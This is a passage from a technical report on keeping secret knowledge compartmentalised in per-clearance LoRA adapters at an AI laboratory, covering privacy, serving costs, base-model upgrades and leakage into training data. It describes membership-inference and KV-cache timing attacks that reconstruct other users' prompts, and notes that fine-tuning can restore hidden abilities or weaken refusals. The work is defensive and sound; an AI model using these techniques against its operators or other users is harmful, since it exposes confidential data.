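Auditors can use membership inference to check that compartments are separate, and attackers can use it to confirm a guess about what an adapter was trained on. It doesn't produce secrets, because the attacker has to supply the text to be tested. But a competitor with a leaked memo of doubtful origin could check whether the laboratory's adapter had been trained on it, and treat a match as evidence that the memo was genuine.

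*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such attacks on adapters trained on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. It assumed the attacker had both the adapter and its base model. After three passes over the data, the best attacks on Llama-2-7B scored between 0.72 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Without the base model for comparison, the best scores were 0.69 to 0.74. After ten passes, the scores approached 1.0.

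Those adapters had a rank of only 4. The AdapterSwap adapters had a rank of 64 and trained for ten passes, so a compartment's adapter built that way would probably be much easier to attack. Attacks on fine-tuned models are also improving. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that compares the model with a reference model over many short stretches of a text, which reduces the distortion from a few rare words. It beat every other attack tested on every dataset.

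The attacks are harder for users who can only query the model, because they require the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, and commercial services usually don't reveal enough of them. The laboratory's gateway should return only the text of an answer, even to staff who find the probabilities convenient for debugging.

Ran and colleagues also tried simple defences, including dropout, which switches off a random share of connections at each training step. Switching off 95% of them lowered the best attack score by up to 0.15, and the model performed almost as well as before. Leaving two kinds of matrix in each layer without adapters lowered the scores by 0.09 to 0.15. This barely affected performance on news and conversations but made the model moderately worse at medical questions. The researchers suggest that medical knowledge may depend on those matrices. If so, the defence worked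 partly by keeping the adapter from learning the facts.

### Private training

Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead of a lower score on known attacks. In each training step, the system computes the change that every record would make to the adapter, called its gradient $g_i$. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ and adds random noise to the total:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

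where $n$ is the number of records in the batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. No record can then move the weights by more than a small amount, and the noise hides whether it did. A smaller $\varepsilon$, the bound on one record's influence, requires more noise.

The table gives Ran and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B. Their paper labels average log loss as perplexity, so the perplexities here are the exponentials of its figures.

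| Data | Best attack, ordinary training | Best attack, ε = 10 | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, ε = 10 | Perplexity, ε = 0.1 | Training time with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.77 | 0.54 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 31 times longer |
| Conversations | 0.72 | 0.53 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 7 times longer |
| Medical questions | 0.78 | 0.53 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 11 times longer |

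Even the weakest setting reduced the attacks' success almost to chance. Perplexity rose by 4% to 15%, which many organisations could accept. Ran and colleagues still consider the method impractical because it lowers quality and takes extra computing time. The extra time may matter less for a laboratory with ten small adapters than for a company that trains thousands.

The bigger problem for a compartment is that private training also hides facts from authorised users. If a chip's delivery date appears in only one document, the guarantee stops the adapter from learning much about it, so a chip designer who asks for the date won't get a reliable answer. The adapter can learn a date that appears in a hundred documents, but a guarantee for single documents then protects that date poorly.

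Private training makes more sense when an adapter teaches the model a skill, such as diagnosing failed training runs, and exact facts come from retrieval. Many logs show the same patterns, so the adapter can learn them without depending on any single log. Someone who stole the adapter would get few part numbers or dates but would still get the skill, which may be the more valuable secret.

### The authorised user

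None of these measures stops an authorized user from misusing the adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy, whose system switches adapters with a secret token, exclude this case because such misuse is "indistinguishable from legitimate use". In their design, someone who steals a valid key also gets full answers until the operator revokes the key.

People cleared for a compartment can use its adapter without having access to the file. A chip designer, for example, can get answers about chips through the gateway while the file stays on the server. If the designer changes jobs, the laboratory can cut off gateway access at once, but a copied adapter would keep working. With an open seven-billion-weight base model, it would run on a single good graphics card. The few engineers who train the adapters do need to handle the files, but the laboratory could have them work on machines that can't send data out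 and require a second person to approve any export.

A user without the file can still question the adapter at length. If a compartment holds 50 million tokens and each answer contains 500, extracting it all would take at least 100,000 answers. A person asking 100 questions a day would need almost three years. An agent asking one question a second would need about 28 hours, and someone could then train a copy of the adapter on the answers. In practice both would need longer, because answers would overlap and some would be wrong.

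A daily limit on answers would stop an agent from extracting everything in a compartment, but a user who knows what to look for may need only one answer. That user could also open the original document, so the adapter gives them little new information, but it can let them avoid the document system's alarms. Many organisations notice when an employee who normally opens ten files a day opens a thousand. The same employee could ask an adapter a few dozen broad questions and collect the main points of those files without opening any. The gateway should log answers by compartment and send the counts to the team that monitors file downloads, so that heavy use of the adapter raises the same alarm.

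## What it costs to serve many adapters or many models

An organisation with a separate adapter for each compartment can run all of them on one copy of the base model. If it trains a full model for each compartment, it needs hardware for every copy, including idle ones. Adapters are cheaper because their users share servers, but some kinds of sharing also let users find out about each other's work.

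### How one batch serves several adapters

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU (the processor that runs the model) has to read the model's weights from memory. This takes longer than the arithmetic, so servers group requests into batches and apply each weight to the whole batch after reading it. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for short texts, writing the next token took 11 milliseconds for a single request, and writing one for each request in a batch of 32 took 13 milliseconds.

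Merging a different adapter into the base model for each user would break up these batches. Punica instead leaves the base matrix $W$ unchanged and computes, for request $i$ with adapter $a(i)$,

$$y_i = Wx_i + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_{a(i)}\bigl(A_{a(i)}x_i\bigr).$$

The server calculates $Wx_i$ for the whole batch together, then groups the requests by adapter and adds each group's low-rank product. The second step requires little extra arithmetic because the adapters are small.

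In a test with Llama-2-70B on eight GPUs, Punica generated 441 to 446 tokens per second, whether all requests used the same adapter or each used a different one. The serving program vLLM, which had no adapter support at the time, reached 457 tokens per second when every request used the same model. When requests needed different adapters, vLLM could batch only those that shared an adapter, and its speed fell to between 21 and 25 tokens per second.

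*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) showed that one server could also store thousands of adapters. The system keeps them in main memory and copies only the ones in use to the GPU. With Llama-7B on a single GPU, it answered 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Five separate copies of the model, each with an adapter merged into it, answered 2.04 requests per second in total, and 100 copies did not fit in memory. Merging was faster when there was only one adapter, because it avoided an extra multiplication.

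### Current serving software

These techniques are now standard. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviewed 62 research systems and the documentation of the main serving programs. vLLM and SGLang can both load adapters while running and batch requests for different adapters together. llama.cpp, a program popular on personal computers, lets each request choose an adapter but doesn't batch requests that use different ones. AWS sells multi-adapter serving to cloud customers, with hundreds of adapters behind a single address (*Amazon SageMaker launches Multi-Adapter Model Inference*, 2024).

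Newer research systems report large speed-ups, but many of the figures aren't comparable. Kliukovkin found 27 papers that used "vLLM" as a baseline, but the name covered at least five different set-ups. The reported gains ranged from a few percent to a factor of 57.9. Compared with vLLM's own adapter support, a recent system called LoRazor was up to 3.02 times faster with 128 adapters but only 4% to 12% faster with four. EpiLoRA, another recent system, was 5% to 9% faster with 32. A laboratory with ten adapters can therefore use standard software and lose little speed.

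The security features are less mature. Only one of the 62 systems treated trust as a design goal, and Kliukovkin notes that nobody has yet connected research on adapters for different permissions, such as AC-LoRA, to the serving software. Almost all the systems take the adapter's name from the request, so anyone who can reach the server directly could request the chip-plans adapter. The laboratory therefore has to block every connection except the gateway's and have the gateway fill in the name.

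### Changing adapters in mid-conversation

Switching adapters between conversations is cheap, but switching during one is not. The key-value cache holds two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and an adapter changes both. If $X$ holds the representations of the tokens so far, the keys are

$$K = X(W^K + \Delta^K),$$

where $W^K$ belongs to the base model and $\Delta^K$ to the adapter. Suppose the laboratory's agent has read a 65,000-token training log with the reinforcement learning adapter and now needs the chip-plans adapter. The stored keys and values are wrong for the new adapter, so the server has to process the whole log again.

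Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a chosen token $t$ onwards:

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} X_{<t}\,W^K \\ X_{\ge t}\,(W^K + \Delta^K) \end{bmatrix},$$

with the same rule for the values and for the queries that the model compares with the keys. Before $t$, the cache is identical to the base model's, so every activated adapter can use it. Another adapter still has to process any text that this one writes, but that text is often short.

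Greenewald and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 35 times on models with at most 14 billion weights. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models with up to 123 billion weights, using a version of vLLM with the method built in. With a 65,000-token prompt, an activated adapter produced a 16-token answer up to 58 times faster than an ordinary adapter, and produced its first token more than 100 times faster. The gain is smaller for shorter prompts and for whole tasks in which the model also writes at length.

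Across seven tasks and four models, ordinary adapters scored on average 0.6 points higher in accuracy than activated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual results varied widely. On a task that involved altering Hindi sentences, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86% with an ordinary adapter and 35% with an activated one, though it did better with the activated adapter on several other tasks. Greenewald and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the small datasets.

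The tasks tested were mostly skills, such as classifying text or judging whether documents answer a question. An activated adapter might do worse at recalling a compartment's facts, because it would rely on the base model's processing of the conversation so far, and the base model was never trained on the chip's codename. The laboratory should test recall before relying on activated adapters. If the agent uses one fixed adapter per session, it rarely needs to switch anyway.

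### Ten adapters compared with ten copies

The following example compares the hardware the imaginary laboratory would need for each design. It assumes that:

- The base model has 100 billion weights and takes up 201 GB, and each rank-64 adapter takes up 1.9 GB.
- Each server has eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Li and colleagues ran a 123-billion-weight model on this hardware, so the laboratory's model should fit with room for its caches.
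- A server with one merged copy can handle 100 requests at once. Separate adapters slow it by 10%, so it can handle 90. (With one adapter on a seven-billion-weight model, Punica was about 8% slower than vLLM with none.)
- At the busiest moment, the ten compartments receive 60, 30, 15, 10, 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2 requests, or 150 in total.
- Each request uses one compartment, each copy has its own servers, and the laboratory keeps no spares.

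| | Ten full copies | One base model with ten adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for one set of weights | 2,010 GB | 220 GB |
| Servers for 150 requests | 10 | 2 |
| Capacity in use | 15% | 83% |
| Servers for 1,500 requests | 18 | 17 |
| Capacity in use | 83% | 98% |

At the lower level of demand, the copies need five times as many servers, and the least popular copy uses only 2% of its server. When demand is ten times as high, the difference almost disappears because most copies have enough work to keep their servers busy. The copies also avoid the 10% slowdown. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents may therefore pay little extra for full separation.

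Users with several clearances change this comparison. If the laboratory trains a model for each of its 30 clearances, it needs at least 30 servers, even if each server receives few requests. Thirty adapters would take up only 57 GB and would fit alongside one base model.

One server can also run several copies, one at a time, if their users are willing to wait. Reading 201 GB from a disk at 5 GB per second takes about 40 seconds, which is acceptable for an agent's overnight job but not for a person waiting for an answer. The server would have to clear its memory each time it switches copies, before loading the next one.

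### What a shared cache reveals

Shared servers often save more time through prefix caching, which reuses the key-value cache between users. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server processes that text once and uses the stored result for the second prompt. Anyone who measures how quickly an answer starts can notice this reuse. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a small model on a recent version of vLLM with prompts that shared 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the text was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was in the cache.

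An attacker can use this difference to test guesses about someone else's prompt, because a quick response means somebody recently sent the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists several published attacks that need only ordinary query access. PromptPeek reconstructed whole prompts 95% of the time, with 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89% of the time, with about 113.

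Recent versions of vLLM make this kind of reconstruction much harder because they store text in blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuse only complete blocks. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an attacker who knows nothing about a block faces about $10^{83}$ possibilities. But Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a template. If the laboratory's purchasing staff all use the same order form, a curious colleague knows everything except the supplier's name and can test fifteen candidates with one request each.

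*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies how the timing signal becomes unreliable when many requests compete for the server. This contention may protect a busy service, but an employee could wait until night, when traffic is lower.

Separate adapters block part of this attack. By default, vLLM includes the adapter's identifier when it labels a cache entry, so a user can't detect text that someone else processed with a different adapter. But if an agent uses the reinforcement learning adapter while its prompt contains a page of the chip plans, a researcher who uses the same adapter but has no clearance for chip plans could test guesses about that page.

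Retrieval is more exposed to leaks through the cache, because everyone uses the same base model and the system puts restricted documents into the prompts. A laboratory could keep its chip plans out of the weights and still leak them this way. Activated LoRA also increases the exposure, because Li and colleagues removed the adapter's identifier from cache entries for text before the activation point so that different adapters could share those entries.

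### The cost of turning sharing off

The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate cache, which OpenAI and DeepSeek already do, according to Chu and colleagues. In their tests on conversations, separate caches increased the time to the first token by 50% on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and by 118% on DeepSeek-R1. With Llama-2-70B, the increase was between 8% and 39%, depending on how much text users had in common.

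SafeKV keeps new cache entries private until a detector finds nothing sensitive in them. This cut the extra delay to 12% on Qwen and 34% on DeepSeek-R1. *CachePrune* (2026) is also designed to share the harmless parts of a prompt and withhold the rest. SafeKV stopped just over 94% of attacks on average, which isn't enough for chip plans. Its tests also used personal data such as names and account numbers, which are much easier to recognise than a secret training method.

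The laboratory can avoid judging the text by giving each clearance its own cache. vLLM lets an operator add a secret value, called a salt, to the calculation that labels cache entries:

$$h_0 = H(\sigma \,\|\, \text{first block}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1} \,\|\, \text{block } j).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns text into a short code, and $\|$ joins the two parts. Each label depends on the one before it, so two requests with different salts $\sigma$ never share a cache entry. Addagada proposes a salt for each user. If the laboratory instead uses one for each clearance, only people who may read the same documents share a cache. An agent that runs a task with fewer compartments than it is cleared for should get the salt for the task's compartments.

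This should cost less than separate caches for every user, especially for agents. Chu and colleagues found that in one set of long conversations, 31% of the text could be reused from the same user's earlier requests and only 9% from other users' requests. In ShareGPT, the dataset they used for their conversation tests, the figures were 7% and 25%. An agent that keeps returning to its own long conversation is more like the first case.

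Public text at the start of a prompt, such as standard instructions, could stay in a cache shared by all users. Addagada estimates that sharing only the public tokens keeps 93% of the time saved if they make up 2,000 of a prompt's 2,119 tokens, and 63% if they make up 1,500. vLLM currently applies the salt from the first block, so the laboratory would have to modify it to share this text. Addagada measured the timing signal on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation.

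Even with salting, response times can reveal activity in other compartments. Answers slow down when another compartment is busy, which could reveal that a project is close to a deadline. If the GPU has room for only a few adapters, a delay while one loads can reveal that others have been in use. The laboratory can prevent the second leak by keeping all ten adapters loaded, since they need only 19 GB.

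Rounding errors are another problem for auditors. Kliukovkin cites a November 2026 preprint which found that the code vLLM uses for adapter multiplications can give slightly different results each time it runs. An auditor would need a deterministic version of that code to check that deleting an adapter leaves other users' probabilities exactly the same.

The laboratory could buy a separate server for its most sensitive compartment, the list of known weaknesses in safeguards. In the example with 150 requests, this raises the total from two servers to three. That seems a reasonable price when the alternative is proving that a shared server has no remaining leaks. The laboratory would still keep most of the savings from sharing servers among the other nine compartments.

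### Adapters on mixture-of-experts models

The example assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, and adapters on these are larger and harder to serve. An adapter that covers the experts needs a separate pair of low-rank matrices for each expert, and the server has to sort tokens by both expert and adapter.

The experts' matrices are also often small, so an adapter of a given rank adds proportionally more weights. A rank-64 adapter adds 11.5% to a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 768 outputs, but only 3.1% to a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Ten adapters at 11.5% each would take up more memory than the experts themselves, but far less than ten copies of the experts. The laboratory could adapt only the attention matrices, but each adapter would then have less capacity to store facts.

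Only three of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's review were designed for these models. One of them, *InfiniLoRA* (2026), runs the adapters on a separate server that several copies of the base model share. It handled 3.05 times as many requests as S-LoRA within its latency limits. A laboratory that used it would have another machine that processes every compartment's requests and needs the same protection.

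Standard software now has better support for serving adapters. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) describes how AWS and vLLM's developers added efficient adapter serving for open mixture-of-experts models such as GPT-OSS and Qwen. They did this because customers were paying for GPUs that sat idle when a custom model received too few requests.

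### Whether customers can train adapters on commercial models

An AI laboratory can train adapters on its own models, but other organisations depend on what suppliers allow. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for self-service fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

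OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen behind its best models. A developer complained in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In April, a reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's documentation listed no GPT-5 models for fine-tuning.

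Customers can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. The retirement date for GPT-4.1 nano was 23 October 2026, and the replacement OpenAI suggested, GPT-5 nano, didn't support fine-tuning when OpenAI announced the change. A company that had trained one model per compartment on GPT-4.1 nano would have had to train them all again on a different base model. A company that uses an open-weight model avoids forced retirement because it can keep running its own copy indefinitely.

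## Keeping compartment models current when the base model changes

An organisation that trains one adapter per compartment has to replace every adapter when it changes the base model. OpenAI's customers have to replace their fine-tuned models when the company retires the base model. A laboratory that builds its own models may have to replace its adapters several times a year.

An adapter depends on its base model because its update $BA$ corrects one particular matrix $W$. During training, $A$ learns to respond to certain patterns in the numbers that reach the matrix, and $B$ learns to produce changes that the later layers can use. After an upgrade, the layer computes

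$$y = W'x' + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx',$$

where $W'$ is the new matrix and $x'$ is the input from the new model's earlier layers. The old patterns may now mean something else or may have disappeared.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when old adapters run on a changed base model, using adapters that predict which of 15 tags a particular person would give a film. The first test used a refresh of Qwen3-4B that changed the weights but kept the architecture. The old adapters still loaded, but average accuracy across 19 users fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and the model got 23% of its previously correct answers wrong.

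An adapter built for one generation of a model can be impossible to load on the next. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor Qwen3.5-2B has 24, and 18 of those use a different kind of attention that lacks some of the matrices the old adapter was built for. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

### The work for ten compartments

Base models change often. The Qwen3-4B refresh came out in July 2025, and Qwen3.5 followed in 2026. Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June, although a new product name doesn't prove that the weights are new.

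Suppose the laboratory adopts four new base models a year. It has ten single-compartment adapters and 30 joint ones that cover three compartments each, so every upgrade requires 100 times the training needed for one compartment. Training on one compartment takes roughly 140 GPU-hours if the compartment holds 50 million tokens, training makes ten passes, the base model has 100 billion weights and each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second. The whole upgrade would take about a week on ten eight-GPU servers, which is little computing for a laboratory that can train the base model itself.

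Testing is harder to speed up. The laboratory has to check each single adapter for leaks from nine other compartments and each joint adapter for leaks from seven, which makes 300 checks per upgrade. Someone also has to judge whether the answers are still good. For the chip-plans adapter, only people with clearance for chip plans can do that, so the chip designers have to do it. If reviewing and approving one adapter takes half a day, 40 adapters take 20 working days per upgrade, or 80 a year.

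Average accuracy is not enough for this review. When Chen and colleagues retrained the film adapters on the original data, average accuracy stayed level or rose in all three upgrades to a new generation, but the new models failed 15% to 21% of the questions that the old models had answered correctly. Some of these errors were probably due to random variation between training runs, but a chip designer who relied on one of the wrong answers would still be misled.

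Updating adapters also takes a lot of computing for companies with many customers. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a provider with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 GPU-hours per base model upgrade, or four GPU-hours per adapter.

Customers may not be able to retrain at all. In a forum thread about Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked for a version that would work with the system model in OS 27 and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of that release. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page confirms that the last version of the toolkit is incompatible with the new operating systems.

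### Reusing the old update

A laboratory that still has a compartment's documents can retrain on them. Other methods are meant for cases where the documents are gone or the people doing the upgrade are not allowed to see them.

*PortLLM* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2024) simply adds the old update to the new model's weights. On seven tasks with Mistral-7B, this method scored higher than retraining or within about one percentage point of it. But the "new version" was the same model after further training on a single public dataset, a much smaller change than most releases.

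They argue that the method works because the difference between the old update and a retrained one is very small compared with the model's weights. This is weak evidence, because an adapter is also tiny compared with those weights and still has a large effect. On one of their tasks, identifying what pronouns refer to, the updated model scored 57.7% without the adapter and 83.1% with it.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested larger changes to the base model in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took five checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's training, fine-tuned each on mathematics, and added the resulting updates to the other checkpoints. The table shows how well the final checkpoint then solved school mathematics problems.

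| Source of the update | Accuracy of the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| No update | 65.5% |
| Checkpoint after 300,000 steps of the first training stage | 19.6% |
| Checkpoint after 600,000 steps | 17.3% |
| End of the first stage, after 929,000 steps | 70.3% |
| Halfway through the second stage | 77.1% |
| The final checkpoint itself | 75.5% |

An update from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as fresh training, but one from a distant checkpoint was much worse than no update. The method worked fairly well between two real releases, Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Adding Llama 3.0's instruction training to the Llama 3.1 base model raised its score on the same problems from 56.6% to 79.8%, compared with 86.5% for the official instruction-tuned model.

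An old update can also be a starting point for retraining. Xu and colleagues combine it with the change in the base model, search for the best strength for each, and continue training on the original task. On a test of logical relations between sentences, this reached the target accuracy after 8 hours, compared with 71 hours when training from scratch. The method saves time but still requires the compartment's data.

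*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) prepares adapters for later base-model updates by training them to depend less on knowledge in the model's feed-forward layers, which updates change most. According to the paper, moving an adapter to a base model trained from scratch with a different random initialization remains infeasible.

### Projecting an adapter onto another model

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, try to translate the update mathematically. They use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each matrix of the new model acts most strongly. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are its strongest output and input directions, the translated update is

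$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = UU^{\top}\,\Delta W_{\text{old}}\,VV^{\top}.$$

This keeps the part of the old update that lies along those directions and discards the rest. It needs no data or training, but the main tests were on image generators. The original adapter must also have been trained to stay within the old model's strongest directions. *GRAFT* (2026) points out that an ordinary adapter would first have to be retrained on its original data. The design also works by strengthening or weakening features the base model already has, so it seems poorly suited to storing a fact such as a chip's codename.

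*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) projects ordinary adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to about three billion weights. Averaging the paper's individual results gives an improvement over the base models of 0.67% for projected adapters and 1.32% for adapters trained directly, so projection achieved only about half the benefit. The paper itself reports closer averages of 0.85% and 0.98%. Projection fell furthest short where direct training helped most. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, direct training improved Llama by 7.7% and projection by 0.2%.

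Chen and colleagues also tried LoRASuite, an older method that maps an adapter onto a model with different dimensions. An adapter moved this way from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini had 8.9% accuracy on film tags, compared with 26.3% for Phi-4-mini with no adapter. They had to write their own version of LoRASuite for these models, so this may not be the method's best result.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which also transfers fine-tuning between versions without data, recommends continued monitoring and validation of the results. A laboratory using one of these methods would therefore avoid the training, which is fairly inexpensive, but would still have to test the results.

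### Using the old model as a teacher

The old model can also be used to train an adapter for the new one. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the new base model writes practice questions from five examples. A filter keeps the questions that resemble the original training data. The old model answers them with its adapter attached, and the new adapter is trained on those answers.

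On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B scored 43.3% with its adapters. Llama-2-13B scored 37.9% without adapters and 43.4% with adapters transferred from the smaller model, or 42.0% if the researchers skipped the filter. Each transfer took about ten hours on one GPU. On the MMLU exam, the larger model already scored higher without an adapter (53.7%) than the smaller one did with an adapter (45.9%), so the MMLU results are weak evidence of how much knowledge the transfer preserved.

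Chen and colleagues' results are more useful because the new model could not already have learned each user's habits. Their system, Heirloom, trains the new adapter to match the old model's probability for each film tag. It can use either film descriptions saved on the phone, without the user's own tags, or descriptions that the new model generates.

| Upgrade | Before | New model, general adapter | Taught with saved inputs | Taught with invented inputs | Retrained on original data |
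|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | 53.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 56.7% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 54.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-4B refresh | 58.9% | 44.5% | 58.1% | 55.7% | 58.3% |

This is the best evidence that a transfer can work when the architecture changes. But choosing among 15 tags is much easier to teach than a collection of facts. When the task was to write headlines in a user's style, retraining on the original data worked clearly better than the transfer. The new adapter also tends to copy the old model's mistakes.

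For the chip plans, the main difficulty is choosing the right questions. A new base model that has never seen a codename can't generate questions about it, and any fact the questions miss may be lost. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) generates prompts from a few examples and uses the difference in perplexity between the fine-tuned model and its base to find those that draw on specialised knowledge. This filter seems well suited to facts, but when Chen and colleagues adapted it for film tags, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 points compared with unfiltered prompts.

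### Whether the transfer data stays inside the compartment

Wang and colleagues designed Trans-LoRA so that a cloud provider could upgrade customers' adapters without keeping their data. But the provider still runs the old adapter and stores its answers, which may contain the chip plans if the adapter was trained on them. The laboratory should apply the chip-plans label to the whole synthetic dataset, run the transfer on machines approved for that compartment, and delete the dataset afterwards. Heirloom likewise keeps the old model's outputs on the phone and deletes them after the transfer.

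The five examples need the same protection unless someone has removed the secrets from them. Wang and colleagues suggest doing this, but it is harder for a page of chip plans than for an exam question.

The filter, a small adapter trained to recognise whether a text comes from the original dataset, is easier to overlook. The provider keeps it for all later upgrades. Someone who obtained it could use it for something much like membership inference, by submitting a rumoured specification and checking whether the filter accepted it. The result would often be wrong, because the filter is meant to accept convincing imitations, but the filter should still carry the compartment's label and be deleted with the compartment's other files.

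A transfer can also undo a deletion. If a supplier withdraws its documents and the laboratory later uses an old copy of the adapter as a teacher, the new adapter may learn the supplier's information again. The laboratory should therefore transfer only from the current adapter. Even if it has destroyed the source documents, it isn't entitled to keep their contents in a new set of weights.

### Safety tests for every variant

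Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken that training. In experiments on password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately restored abilities that earlier training had hidden, using a small amount of further training. Fine-tuning on harmless documents can also weaken refusals unintentionally, because nothing in those documents reinforces them.

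Safety tests on the base model therefore don't cover its adapters. Wang and colleagues rely on the developers of their base models for protection against harmful output, which leaves open how the transferred adapters affect that protection. An adapter distilled from an older model might even bring back a weakness that was fixed in the new base model.

After each base model upgrade, the laboratory should run the same set of dangerous requests on the new model alone and with each of its 40 adapters, then investigate any adapter that makes refusals less frequent. Four upgrades a year would require 164 rounds of tests. The adapter for known weaknesses in safeguards needs the most attention because its training documents probably contain successful attacks. Full model variants and merged adapters need the same tests.

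### Staying on an older model

The laboratory could reduce this work by upgrading less often, but isolated government systems already lag behind public ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft announced its isolated version for intelligence agencies 14 months later. GPT-4o received top-secret approval eight months after its public release. These are only two cases, both from before 2026, and neither involved retraining on secret data, which would have added to the delay. At four releases a year, an eight-month lag leaves users two or three versions behind. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week".

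How much a lag matters depends on what the adapter adds. In the film experiments, the old models with personal adapters beat the new ones without them by 12 to 15 points, so users would have been better off keeping the old model until its adapter was properly transferred. On MMLU, the new Llama without an adapter beat the old one with an adapter. The laboratory could make the same comparison for each compartment and skip an upgrade if the old model with its adapter still gives better answers.

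Keeping several base models usually means running a separate server for each. It also prevents users with several clearances from combining adapters trained for different base models. For example, if the chip-plans adapter stays on last year's model and the reinforcement learning adapter moves to this year's, the laboratory's research agent can't load both at once. Adapters for compartments that people often use together should therefore move to a new base model at the same time.

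Retrieval avoids most of the problem, since the documents and their access lists stay the same when the model changes. The laboratory still has to test the new model, but it has no adapters to retrain. If it also replaces the embedding model, it has to recompute the stored vectors, which takes no training. Retrieval did poorly on film tags, where new models given eight of a user's labelled examples in the prompt scored 6 to 15 points below the old personal models. But those small models had to infer a user's taste from a few examples, which is much harder than looking up a chip's delivery date.

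## How restricted knowledge reaches general training data

Separate adapters protect a secret only if the base model doesn't contain it. Even if the current base model doesn't, the next one may, because developers often train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a model with an adapter trained on chip plans wrote some of that text, the plans can end up in weights that everyone uses.

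### A comment in a launch script

Suppose the laboratory's AI research agent is preparing a reinforcement learning run on the new chips. With the chip-plans adapter loaded, it chooses a batch size of 48 because the chip will have 160 GB of memory instead of the planned 192 GB, and it gives this reason in a comment in the launch script. The script goes into a code repository that all 500 staff can read, and other agents copy the comment into four more scripts.

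Some months later, the team building the next base model adds the repository to its training data so that the model learns the laboratory's coding style. The team removes passwords and customer names but has no reason to look for a comment about batch size. The five copies make the model more likely to memorise the figure. Once the model is in service, anyone who asks about the chip's memory may get the right answer, including customers if the laboratory sells access to the model.

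The gateway would not detect the problem, because it would still load only permitted adapters. Deleting the chip-plans adapter wouldn't remove the figure from the base model, and approximate unlearning might only hide it. Even removing the comment before training might not be enough, since an engineer who knows the size of the model could work out the memory from the batch size.

Restricted knowledge can also reach training data through logs of staff conversations with the model, which contain the model's answers and anything staff paste into their questions. Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model writes, can contain secrets if the model was using a restricted adapter or had access to a restricted document when it wrote them.

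Feedback can pass on a secret that appears in no document. Suppose the general model makes fifteen guesses at the new chip's supplier, each naming a different company, and a chip designer approves only the correct one. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to name that company, although the designer never typed the name.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can reveal more than the teacher's text because developers often train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. A teacher with the chip-plans adapter might output a refusal instead of the supplier's name, yet assign the name a high probability at the point where it would have appeared.

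### Traits that pass through unrelated text

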